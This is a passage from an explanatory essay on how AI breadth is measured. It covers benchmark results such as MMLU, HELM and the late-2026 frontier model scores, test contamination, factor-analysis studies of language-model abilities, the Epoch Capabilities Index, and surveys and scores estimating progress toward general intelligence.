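| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions from memory | 29.9% | 36.6%, a model fine-tuned to do this |
| Reversed words | Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.4% | |

Similar tasks could give very different results. TriviaQA and Natural Questions both consist of factual questions, but GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned model on TriviaQA and lost to it on Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that Natural Questions depends more on fine details from Wikipedia. They also tried several wordings of WiC, but GPT-3 never scored far above chance.

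### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free sources such as practice papers for professional exams. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers tested GPT-3 by few-shot prompting, with up to five solved questions from the same subject, and took the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer.

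GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall. Its best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%. Three smaller versions of the model scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, which is no better than guessing.

Lucky guesses inflate these scores. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + 0.25 × (1 − k). By this formula, GPT-3's score of 43.9% means it knew about 25% of the answers. The same calculation gives 59% for US foreign policy and 1% for college chemistry. This correction is rough because a model that can rule out some of the options will guess better than chance.

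People without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the results of top exam candidates where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere. No single person is an expert in all 57 subjects, so this estimate describes a team of specialists. GPT-3 scored higher than the untrained people but much lower than the estimate for specialists.

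Nine of GPT-3's ten worst MMLU subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could state the rule for the order of operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. UnifiedQA, a model with a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 48.9% on the benchmark after fine-tuning on other question-answering data. So an MMLU score reflects training in question answering as well as breadth of knowledge.

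### BIG-bench and HELM

BIG-bench went beyond academic subjects. Its 450 authors, from 132 institutions, contributed 204 tasks that they believed were too hard for the models of the time. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author was one of the 450, larger models did better but still performed poorly compared with human raters. Scores rose gradually with model size on tasks that relied on knowledge, but tended to jump at a particular size on tasks with several steps or a strict scoring rule. Counting the tasks a model has "solved" will therefore show sudden gains in breadth that may come from the scoring rule.

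Even with many tests available, models are hard to compare if each developer chooses different ones. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that the average model had published results for only 17.9% of their 16 core tests, or about three. Two well-known models, T5 and one of Anthropic's, had no test in common in their original papers. Liang and colleagues raised the coverage to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions, with the same five examples in the prompt.

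Their benchmark, HELM, has 42 scenarios. Each core scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. HELM's seven metrics include accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness to small changes in the input. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 72.6% on questions about stories, the third-best result. Its score fell to 38.9% when the researchers counted its worst result over changes such as typing errors.

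HELM's most useful addition is a list of what it leaves out. Liang and colleagues first mapped the possible uses of language models and then chose which ones to test, so readers can see the gaps. The largest gap is that all the core scenarios are in English. HELM also uses the same prompts for every model, which may suit some models much better than others, because the details of a prompt can move one model's score on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

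### Why the number of tasks is not a unit

BIG-bench has 204 tasks and MMLU has 57, but BIG-bench isn't necessarily 3.6 times as broad, because the number of tasks depends on how designers divide the subjects. MMLU counts high-school psychology and professional psychology as two tasks, but its designers could have merged them or split each by topic. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that a standard set of Atari games also has 57 members, which is no reason to think that the games cover as much as MMLU's subjects.

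GPT-3's arithmetic results show how much an average can depend on the number of tests used for each skill. Brown and colleagues split arithmetic into ten tests. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, 25% to 26% of four-digit sums and 9% to 10% of five-digit sums. Its average over all ten tests was about 49%, and it scored 71.2% on TriviaQA. The combined average is about 60% if arithmetic counts as one test, but about 51% if it counts as ten.

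| How arithmetic enters the average | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition only | 86% |
| Ten tests averaged into one task | 60% |
| Ten tests as ten separate tasks | 51% |
| Five-digit addition only | 40% |

Five operations and ten lengths of number would make fifty arithmetic tasks. Trivia would then determine only 2% of the result.

A chess engine benefits even more from a favourable count. If we add chess to MMLU as a 58th task, an engine that plays perfectly but can't read scores 1/58, or 1.7%, and GPT-3 scores 43.1% if it gets nothing for chess. If we instead add 1,000 chess problems and count each as a task, the engine scores 94.6% and GPT-3 scores 2.4%. Calling chess one task seems more sensible, but MMLU splits mathematics into several tasks, and a designer could split chess the same way into openings, endgames and puzzles.

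### Results in late 2026

By September 2026, leading models scored nearly perfectly on some very difficult tests and failed about half the items on others. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, using figures from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
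| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard questions from many academic fields | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% |

OpenAI tested its own models and published each model's best score at any level of effort. There is outside evidence for some of the figures. In a post that eChai Ventures republished, Wade Foster of Zapier, the software company that owns AutomationBench, gives the same 41.4% for Astra as OpenAI does and describes it as the highest score Zapier has recorded. But he gives 28.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI reports 18.1%, so Astra's improvement is either about 13 or about 23 points, depending on which figure is right.

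Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, also ranked Astra first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on its own version of AutomationBench. The FrontierMath result warrants more caution because OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. The software company Vellum says that Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, disclosed this.

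Whether Astra or Fable 5.1 has the higher average depends on the tests. The average of the five scores is 70% for Astra and 67% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's table also includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a different set of tests, and Fable 5.1 leads on that index by 65.7 to 61.2.

An average also hides failures that matter to users. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. Astra's rate was 51%, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% but still surprisingly high for a model that can solve almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

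### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers often call this unevenness jaggedness. The term goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, which found that AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that the weak spots are hard to predict. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that seems almost the same.

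We could try to measure jaggedness as the standard deviation of a model's scores. For the five tests above, this is 22.7 points for Astra and 22.5 for Fable 5.1. The spreads are nearly equal and both models do well on the same two tests, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the tests. If Zapier replaced half the items in AutomationBench with easy ones, both models would look less jagged without having changed.

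Subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes the effect of test difficulty. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 ranges from −7.8 to 10.0 points, with a standard deviation of only 6.5. But the subtraction also removes any weakness the two models share, and shared weaknesses seem to be common. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several AI systems. The systems differed in overall level, but their abilities ranked in largely the same order. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest, while planning actions, using means to reach an end, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest.

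Human results on the same tests are a more useful baseline for measuring how AI differs from people. If people score 92% on a test where a model scores 50%, the model has a gap that its score alone wouldn't reveal. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets the best AI score it cites beside a human score for each of several benchmarks, and warns that readers can't compare scores across benchmarks.

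Such profiles go out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, which appeared in July 2026, lists the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as a lasting human advantage, citing an AI score of 4.9% from a 2025 paper. OpenAI's table gives 95.0% for Astra and 92.5% for its predecessor.

A model can also be uneven within a single task. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asks each question in many different wordings. A question's accessibility is how readily the model answers it correctly across these wordings, and the accessibilities of all the questions form the model's profile. Suppose one model answers five out of ten questions correctly in every wording and always fails the other five, while another answers each of the ten correctly in half of its wordings. A test with one wording per question would give both models about 50%, so it would not show that the second can answer twice as many questions,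 but less reliably. The paper found differences in reliability even between models with almost equal ordinary scores.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) try to explain this unevenness by treating training as a limited amount of change to a model's parameters, divided among its abilities. They prove that if a few abilities keep receiving most of that change, the gains in ability must be uneven by at least a certain amount. Their theory predicts that making a model larger won't necessarily even out its abilities, and that adding training goals for neglected abilities can revive them. The explanation is plausible, but the proof is about a mathematical model of training. The theory could explain why different companies' systems have similar profiles if the companies train for similar things, but the profiles could also be similar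 because some abilities are harder to learn from text.

### Leaked, broken and convenient questions

A model may do well on a test because it has seen the questions before. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have been too expensive. They therefore searched for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and recalculated the scores without them. In a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the items.

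Most scores hardly changed without the flagged items. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the check flagged 29% of the items, and GPT-3 scored three percentage points lower on the rest. On three reading tests it flagged over 90%, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions and answers. So leaked text was common in GPT-3's tests but probably didn't explain its results, though the remaining items may have been easier or harder than the flagged ones.

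Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out when anyone can download the answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained "cheating" models on the test questions of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM.

New questions are a better safeguard. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that models might have learned about old flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memory. Either way, Astra's perfect score on the old version didn't mean that it could exploit almost any flaw.

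Some test items are broken, for example because the answer key is wrong or an automatic check rejects correct solutions. OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of the items in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, are broken. If no correct solution could pass those items, a perfect model would score 70%, and a model that scored 60% would have solved 86% of the working items. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Astra's 97.6% is a score on that version.

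Faulty items distort comparisons between models most when scores are near the top of the scale. Once the best models have solved nearly everything solvable, the remaining differences between them may depend mostly on the faults, whereas at scores of 30% the faults only add noise.

Ease of scoring also influences which tasks get into a benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues considered testing the text that models write, but decided it was too hard to evaluate and made all 15,908 questions multiple choice. A computer could then mark every answer, but the test left out essays, conversation and any work that takes more than one step, so a model could do very well on all 57 subjects and still write bad emails. Newer benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench cover long pieces of work, but they also favour work whose result a program can check.

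### Whether a finite test can represent general ability

Some critics object to the whole idea of a general benchmark, so better questions would not satisfy them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world and has rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. On this view, adding tasks to a benchmark would not make it general, because no finite set of tasks can cover everything.

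Raji and colleagues use two examples, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tests. GLUE's designers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30 and kept nine, largely for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. Nearly half of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues conclude that these collections reflect what was convenient for their makers, so a high score is poor evidence of general vision or general language understanding.

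They also object to averaging, citing the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff. Identifying irises with 80% accuracy may be good enough for a botanist, but someone who wants to eat wild mushrooms may need 99%. An average counts a five-point gain equally in both cases. One could weight the tests by how much each gain matters, but the weights would depend on the user, as in the formula by Schellaert and colleagues.

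The museum argument is weaker than it looks, because a test can be informative about tasks it doesn't include. A poll of 1,000 people can estimate the views of a whole country to within about three percentage points. Similarly, a varied sample of tasks might predict how a model will do on other tasks.

GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, allow a small check of this reply. GPT-3 averaged 71.8% across the eight tasks. It scored 49.4% on one of them, WiC, and averaged 75% on the other seven, so that average would have predicted its WiC score badly. Predicting each task's score from the average of the other seven gives an average error of about 15 points for GPT-3 and about 7.5 points for BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model. BERT-Large had been fine-tuned for the tasks, however, so its more even scores don't make it the more general model.

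Predictions improve when they take into account what each task requires. The demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues, described above, could be used to predict which questions a model would get right on entirely new benchmarks much better than chance, though far from perfectly. This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Raji and colleagues' argument, which is that a score on a fixed set of tasks means nothing beyond that set. Researchers can also measure how far results on different tests rise and fall together.

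Still, a poll is reliable only for the population it samples, and the error bound cited by Dhar and colleagues has the same limit. Nobody chose the subjects in MMLU or the tasks in BIG-bench at random from a list of all tasks, so we can't put a margin of error on the claim that a model that scores 90% on a benchmark will succeed at 90% of other tasks. Adding more tasks of the same type wouldn't fix this, just as polling more people in one city wouldn't make the results more representative of the country.

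*Position* (2025) builds on Raji and colleagues' criticism and proposes that benchmark designers state their theory of capability, meaning what skills they think a model has and how those skills produce its answers. Other researchers could then check whether the theory predicts results on new tasks. Raji and colleagues recommend replacing general benchmarks with tests for specific, clearly described uses and close study of how systems fail. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to use a model for a particular job, but comparing the breadth of two models still requires results on many different tasks and a defensible way to combine them.

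## Looking for one general factor behind the scores

If models that do well on one test also do well on most others, a few tests can stand in for many, and one number may summarise much of the difference between models. Psychologists developed factor analysis to look for this pattern in people. From a table of scores, it estimates how many separate abilities are needed to account for the correlations between the tests.

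### A small example

Suppose five models take three tests and get these percentages:

| Model | Reading | Maths | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| E | 70 | 40 | 70 |

Models that score higher on reading also tend to score higher on maths and facts, with a correlation of 0.8 in each case. The correlation between maths and facts is 0.7.

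The simplest explanation is that each model has one hidden ability, the general factor, and that each score combines this ability with something specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. With three tests, we can solve for the squares of the loadings:

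reading: 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.7 = 0.91

maths: 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.70

facts: 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.70

A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor explains. The three squared loadings average 77%, so the factor explains 77% of the variation in the table. With more tests, there is usually no exact solution. Researchers then use software to find the loadings that come closest, and check whether one factor is enough or adding others improves the fit.

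The factor only describes how the models differ from one another. All five models are worse at maths than at facts. If a harder maths test took another ten points off every model's score, the correlations and the factor would stay the same, although each model would be more uneven. And if five models were equally good at everything and their scores differed only by chance, there would be no general factor, even though each model was perfectly general.

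### Spearman's discovery in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on some mental tests usually do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, which he called *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between a wide range of human tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that the general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variation. Researchers have found similar factors in orangutans, dogs and deer.

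Many psychologists identify *g* with general intelligence, but others dispute this. The correlations don't show that the brain has a single mechanism for intelligence, because tests would also correlate if each required several abilities and shared some of them with other tests. They also don't show that someone with a high *g* is equally good at everything.

A factor depends on who takes the tests and which tests they take. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) notes that Spearman's pattern appeared repeatedly in different populations, provided the tests were not too closely tied to a particular culture or education. A Korean vocabulary test, for example, would mostly measure whether someone knows Korean.

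### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the scores of 29 language models, including four sizes of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and the researchers named each after the tasks with the highest loadings on it: comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%).

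The table shows how four of the models scored on each factor. Zero is the sample average, and one unit is roughly a standard deviation. InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest | −2.22 | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| GPT-3, largest | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| InstructGPT, smallest | −2.02 | −4.00 | −0.54 |
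| InstructGPT, largest (latest version) | 1.21 | 0.47 | 3.58 |

The largest GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT have the same number of parameters but differ enormously in reasoning. Across the sample, models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse. This training made the smallest InstructGPT much worse at predicting text, but the largest one predicted text slightly better than the original GPT-3.

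The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of the largest InstructGPT. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and squaring the published scores shows that they account for 78% of the variation in reasoning scores. The factor may therefore reflect how OpenAI trained those two models more than it reflects language models in general. The statistical fit was also poor, at 0.70 on a common index where 0.90 counts as acceptable. Burnell and colleagues got similar factors from a second method better suited to small samples, but they used the same 29 models.

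Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. It listed 3,862 models, many of them slight variations of one another. They removed models with very similar scores or names, which left 591. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. Both figures are higher than is usual for people.

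They expected four narrower abilities under the general one, based on a standard theory of human abilities that the next section covers. That statistical model produced impossible results, and one with only a single factor did not fit well. The version they accepted has a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. They added some of these features after seeing the data, so the exact structure needs checking on other language models.

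The findings of three factors and one factor are more compatible than they seem. Researchers can often divide the same explained variation among factors in more than one way. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and all three correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.51. Applying the calculation from the small example to these correlations gives a general factor that is almost identical to the comprehension factor. With 29 models this is only a rough result, but it shows that several factors can coexist with a general one.

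The high correlations found by Ilić and Gignac are partly due to their choice of tests. Nine of their 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU. The three knowledge tests correlate at 0.98 to 0.99, so they are practically the same test. Many of the tests are also very long, which reduces the effect of luck on the scores. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the usual human figure.

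The researchers acknowledged that their tests cover a narrower range than human intelligence tests and include no spatial tasks. They therefore called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence. They also left open whether it reflects intelligence or only what the models learned in training.

### Whether the factor is only model size

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and that alone could produce a general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters.

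*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined this explanation using 4,395 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared.

Kearns then adjusted the scores to allow for the S-shaped relation between ability and test results, since a score can't go above 100%, and added model size to the calculation. These changes replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the common variation, and a smaller one, which accounted for 14%. He concluded that the general factor was best explained as a stand-in for model size.

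Kearns's own results don't support this very well. When he adjusted the scores but left out size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the dominant factor broke up because of the adjustment for the S-shape, not because of the information about size. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor. After he removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation was still 0.48, about as high as in people.

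Another of his experiments is better evidence that the scores share more than the effect of model size. He left out one task at a time and predicted models' results on it from their results on the other 18. For each task, he fitted the prediction to the weakest 80% of results and tested it on the best 20%. The table gives the average squared error on that best 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
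|---|---|
| Factors, with size included | 1.16 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Principal components are similar to factors but simpler, and they don't separate a common ability from noise in a single test. The first component explained at least 73% of the variation each time. The components predicted better than model size did on all 19 tasks. The difference between the two better methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), so the experiment doesn't show whether one dominant dimension or several smaller ones describes the models better.

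Size here means the number of parameters, which leaves out how much text a model was trained on. A measure of scale that includes both may explain more. Even if scale explained the whole factor, the factor would still be real. Scaling up models would improve many abilities at once, which is roughly what Gwern predicted in his scaling argument.

The components come from earlier work by Ruan and colleagues (2024), which Kearns describes. They collected scores on seven benchmarks for 77 models and found that the first component explained about 80% of the variation and the first three together explained 96.7%. They could predict from the results of weaker models how stronger ones would do on other complex tasks, including some where ability had seemed to appear suddenly.

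| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | | About 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of common variation |

The shares in the last column are not directly comparable because the studies calculated them differently. All four find that language models' results on different tests tend to rise and fall together. However, a study of thousands of models has fewer independent cases than models, because many of the models are modified copies of the same few networks and most have learned from similar text. Companies may also release only the models that do well in their own tests.

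### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension explains most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model a single score. Epoch AI, the organisation that runs FrontierMath, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has one ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

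A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The curve comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It has the same shape as the Elo formula, with benchmarks in place of opponents, except that Elo uses the same slope for every game.

The method estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they take overlap. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 73%, which puts Q 10 points ahead of P in ability. On the second, harder benchmark, Q scores 50% and model R scores 73%, so R is 10 points ahead of Q. R is therefore 20 points ahead of P, although they have no test in common.

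Epoch puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, a difference of 41.2 points. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Astra is 33% more capable.

How much a one-point lead affects scores depends on the benchmark's slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a lead of 41.2 points multiplies the odds of success by about 62, so if GPT-4 scored 10%, we would expect Astra to score 87%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.05, the same lead would raise the score from 10% to only 47%.

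To place GPT-3 on such a scale, we need its results on benchmarks that newer models have also been tested on. Its score of 43.9% on MMLU would give a rough estimate of its ability once we have estimated MMLU's difficulty and slope. A score of zero on a recent, much harder benchmark would help little, because it would only show that GPT-3's ability is somewhere far below the benchmark's difficulty.

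The index measures capability, not generality. It describes every model by one number, so it can't show whether two models with the same number are good at the same things or whether either is good at everything. Hernández-Orallo suggests getting some information about generality from this kind of analysis by checking how closely each system's results follow the fitted curves. A system that fails tests well below its ability and passes others well above it would be less general than one whose results fit. This check is similar to measuring the spread of an agent characteristic curve, but here the tests' difficulties depend on which other systems took them.

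### Adding a chess engine

Adding a specialised system to the table can make a general factor look stronger. Suppose we add a chess engine to the five models and give it zero for reading, maths and facts. The correlations rise from 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.88, 0.94 and 0.83, and the share that the factor explains rises from 77% to 89%. This happens because the engine comes last on all three tests, which fits the pattern of systems doing well on all of them or badly on all of them.

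We can also add a chess test on which the engine scores 100 and the five language models score zero. (Real language models can play some chess, but zeros keep the example simple.) Chess scores then correlate negatively with scores for reading (−0.82), maths (−0.65) and facts (−0.87). The main dimension in the table now separates systems that handle text from one that plays chess, so it would be a mistake to call either end "general intelligence".

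Entering zeros is also questionable, because AlphaZero's chess network cannot take a reading test as input. If we leave those cells blank, we have nothing to correlate. Burnell and colleagues included only models with results missing on fewer than three tasks, a rule that would exclude AlphaZero.

The Epoch index has the same problem. If a system scores zero on every benchmark, lowering its estimated ability always improves the fit slightly, so the calculation never reaches a final estimate. Adding a chess benchmark would give the engine one perfect score, but no single ability value can explain both that score and zeros on everything else.

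We can't use a general factor among language models to judge whether GPT-3 is more general than AlphaZero. The factor describes differences among systems that can all take the same written tests, and researchers chose those tests because language models can attempt them.

### Whether the best game players are the most general

Spearman's law of diminishing returns comes from his comparisons of groups with different levels of ability. In one comparison, the average correlation between tests was 0.78 for people of low ability and 0.47 for people of normal ability.

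The law is disputed. Able people may find many of the questions too easy to need much thought, so their results depend more on specific skills. Hernández-Orallo describes a 1995 experiment that gave harder problems to the more able group. The effect disappeared, and that group's scores even had higher correlations. Able groups may also vary less in ability, which lowers the correlations between their scores.

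Hernández-Orallo's 2019 paper looked for the law in a 2015 video-game competition, where 23 programs played games they had not seen before. The programs could try out moves in a simulator before choosing one. The competition had 49 games with five levels each, and each program attempted every level five times.

The average correlation between scores on the 245 levels was only 0.106, and one factor explained 22% of the variation. So a program that was good at one game was only slightly more likely to be good at another. The competition was meant to encourage general game playing, but he concluded that its best entrants were not really general-purpose players.

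He then ranked the programs by average performance and calculated the correlations within groups of similar strength. The correlations showed no clear trend from the weakest group to the strongest, so there was no sign of diminishing returns. When he used harder levels for stronger groups, judging difficulty by how often programs failed, the correlations rose slightly in some comparisons. Even so, the five best programs had an average correlation of only about 0.13 on the 53 hardest levels.

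These correlations probably understate how much the games had in common. With only five attempts per level, luck could affect the results a lot. On some levels, every program failed, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate, so Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to the results. The correlations for those levels therefore compare only random numbers, which pulls the average towards zero. The comparison by ability is also weak because the smallest groups had just five programs.

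In a second experiment, he used 400 randomly generated programs and 256 artificial worlds. Each world was a row of 21 cells, each containing a zero or a one, that changed according to a fixed rule. A program could move along the row and change cells, and it earned more reward when there were more ones around it. The average correlation between scores in different worlds was 0.125, slightly higher than in the competition, although nobody had designed the programs to be good at anything.

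The common reward could explain this, because a program that wrote ones everywhere would do well in most of the worlds. Hernández-Orallo tested the idea by rewarding zeros instead of ones in half of the worlds and letting the programs observe their rewards. The average correlation fell to 0.004. A similar effect could raise the correlations between language-model benchmarks. If many of them use multiple-choice questions, a model that handles this format well will score higher on all of those, whatever their subject.

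## Putting a percentage on general intelligence

The Epoch index can rank language models, but it has no maximum score, so it can't show how close any of them is to general intelligence. A percentage could, if it had a zero, an end point and equal steps between them. Equal steps are hard to get even for simple skills. Someone who has learned the first 1,000 words on a list of 2,000 knows 50% of the list. But if the list begins with the most common words, the second half will probably take longer to learn, so this person has probably done less than half the work.

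It is also unclear what 0% and 100% general intelligence would mean. 0% could mean no ability at all, or the state of AI at some date. 100% could mean the ability of an average adult, or of an expert in every field.

### Hanson's survey of AI researchers

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research until 1993, collected estimates of progress between 2012 and 2017 and published them in *AI Progress Estimate*. He asked experienced researchers how far their field had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. If A is the state of the field twenty years ago, B is its state now and C is human level, the answer is

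(B − A) / (C − A)

Zero on this scale is therefore the state of the field twenty years earlier. Hanson estimated 5 to 10% for AI research based on probability, and several colleagues at a 2012 conference roughly agreed. The table lists some later answers.

| Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
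| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | |
| Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | |

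At a steady pace, a field that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years needs another 380 years to cover the rest. If it has covered 10%, it needs another 180. Hanson concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

This is weak evidence because only about 15 people answered, mostly researchers Hanson met at conferences and other events, and each had to decide what human level meant. Faltings and Kautz thought constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) had passed human level long ago, while Rossi put the closely related field of constraint reasoning at 10%. They probably had different end points in mind. Hanson did guard against one bias by asking about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that researchers couldn't redefine their field around whatever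 had worked.

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, compared Hanson's results with a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The two surveys asked nearly the same question, but the median answer in Hanson's implied that human-level AI was 372 years away as of 2020, compared with 36 years in the other. Respondents' experience explains part of the gap. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight people with at least twenty years in their field implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten implied 24.

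Both groups could have been describing the same progress correctly. Suppose a field covers 10% of the distance in twenty years, with 8 of those 10 points in the last five. A researcher who was there throughout reports 10% in 20 years, and at that pace the rest would take another 180 years. A researcher who joined five years ago has seen the field cover 8 of the 98 points that remained when they joined, and at that pace the rest would take 56 years. Both estimates assume a constant pace, but 67% of those who answered the 2016 survey thought it was increasing.

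Language is a useful test of such estimates. Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% implied that, at a steady pace, the rest would take another 180 years. Nine years later, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing under the scoring scheme described next. The scheme may set a lower standard than Kautz had in mind, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and the AGI score

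*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its AGI score runs from 0 to 100%, and a system that scores 100% meets this definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis of human test results. The theory arranges abilities in three levels: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as finding the rule behind a series of examples. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that professionals give to one person at a time now follow the theory, at least implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-supported model of human intelligence,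 but they also cite published criticism of it.

The AGI score has ten domains worth 10 points each, and each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, gives 2 points each to arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The table shows the published results.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
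| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
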